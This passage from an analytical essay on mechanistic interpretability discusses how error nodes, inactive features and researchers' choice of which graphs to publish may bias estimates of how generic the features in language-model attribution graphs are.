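Missing features may be why Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of their poems, and why the graphs from Hanna and Ameisen's Chinese experiment often lacked the specific measure word. Both results are consistent with most of the unexplained activity being bespoke, but neither shows that it is.

Error nodes can also hide generic mechanisms. On the multiple-choice question, Kamath and colleagues could not fully trace how the "correct answer" features arise, because error nodes obscured the inputs those features receive from other tokens. The malware request might also involve a general mechanism for reading scrambled text.

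An error of 21.7% does not account for how much the lost activity affects the answer, so it does not mean that about a fifth of each mechanism is missing. Zhuo and colleagues compared four types of transcoder on the same 100 prompts. The type with the worst reconstruction had the second-highest share of influence passing only through features, which they attribute to its larger number of active features per token.

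We can estimate how much the error nodes might change a graph's generic share. Suppose features carry 80% of the influence in a graph, error nodes carry the rest, and the features have a generic share of 0.50. The share for the whole graph could then range from 0.40, if all the activity in the error nodes were bespoke, to 0.60, if it were all generic. The true range could be wider, because an error node may hide a chain of several steps, each with its own influence.

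### Features that stay inactive

A feature can also matter because something has switched it off. Lindsey and colleagues found that in Haiku, features for its role as an assistant promote "can't answer" features by default, and features for familiar names or questions with known answers suppress them. When a user asks about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are inactive, so they don't appear in the graph. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an unknown name, Michael Batkin.

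This default is highly generic because it could affect almost any factual question in a chat, but graphs for questions that Haiku answers will usually omit it. The features that suppress it may be more bespoke, especially if each famous name has its own link to the "can't answer" group.

Ameisen and colleagues can add an inactive feature to a graph if they already suspect it matters, but this wouldn't correct the generic share, because the feature's activation is zero and so are its outgoing edges and node influence. Researchers would instead have to measure how much the answer would change if the feature became active. Ameisen and colleagues suggest looking for candidates by removing active features and recording which inactive ones become active.

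Leaving out inactive features probably lowers the generic share, but this is only an inference from a few known defaults. Features for rival answers can also be inactive because other features suppress them, and many of these suppressed features would be bespoke.

### Which graphs researchers publish

Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were successes. Ameisen and colleagues also focused on cases where attention wasn't central to the computation. Published graphs will therefore tend to omit prompts like the one about Aunt Sally, where the interesting part may be a generic attention head.

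Other kinds of selection could make generic features more common in published graphs than in graphs overall. The Dallas question has a standard form, one right answer and steps that researchers could guess in advance, so features for "capital" and "say a capital" are easy to recognise. A researcher who wants a clear story might keep this graph and abandon one with dozens of weak features that have no obvious connection. Suppose the generic share averages 0.60 in the quarter of graphs that researchers understand and 0.30 in the rest. If only the understood graphs were published, their average would be 0.60, while the average over all graphs would be about 0.38. But researchers also like surprising intermediate steps, such as "rabbit" at the start of a line, and these are often bespoke.

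Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) come closest to a test in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. They had a language model label and group the features in graphs from Gemma-2-2B. The annotating model found a group for the unstated state or country in 97 of 100 two-hop questions about the capitals of states and countries. In two of the other three, it missed features that were in the graph, and in the third, the pruned graph had no such features.

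The researchers then traced 1,000 short passages from Wikipedia. Another language model rated how interesting each graph was. The researchers reviewed ten of the graphs and found two interesting. In one, Gemma continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and river features were active although the passage didn't mention water. In the other, features for several Academy Award categories were active at the same time.

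The researchers looked closely at only ten of the Wikipedia graphs, and one of the five ratings was lower for graphs whose mechanism a knowledgeable person could have guessed, so a clear but predictable graph might have scored badly. The figures of 97% for textbook prompts and 0.2% for ordinary text therefore don't measure how often each gives a clear graph.

The labels would also be a poor basis for estimating the generic share. Patel and colleagues told the language model to leave grammar and prompt-format features ungrouped and to prefer specific names to broad ones, which makes the graphs easier to read but hides many of their most generic features. Researchers could calculate a less selective generic share by counting the features that recur across a similar set of ordinary passages, which requires no labels.

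Researchers can discard much of even a random sample before analysing it. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 926 failures by small Qwen3 models on four benchmarks, using random samples for three of them. They kept only about a fifth, mainly because they required a single wrong token whose replacement would correct the model's response. For most of the failures they kept on three benchmarks, the influence of individual input tokens was enough to suggest a cause. Many of the maths errors remained unexplained even with an attribution graph.

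The nodes in these graphs are whole hidden states, not features, so the study doesn't measure the share of generic features. But its agent-task prompts averaged more than 12,000 tokens, while researchers usually make feature graphs for a sentence or two, which shows how far most published cases are from realistic use. With long prompts, a model's response probably depends more on finding the right earlier passage, and graphs that freeze attention don't explain how the model does this.

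Work on newer models still has the problem of selection. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* covers Gemma-3-4B, but it relies on chosen case studies, circuits that human experts annotated, and frozen attention. Hanna and Ameisen traced models with up to 14 billion parameters, but on tasks designed to reveal planning. In 2026, Luger and colleagues studied attention heads from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024.

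Results from small models may also underestimate reuse in larger ones. Lindsey and colleagues found that features shared between languages were more common in Haiku than in a smaller, less capable model. If other kinds of sharing also increase with capability, the generic share could be higher in today's largest models than in the small open models where researchers have measured it. One comparison of multilingual features is limited evidence of this trend, though, because a larger model may also learn many more narrow facts.
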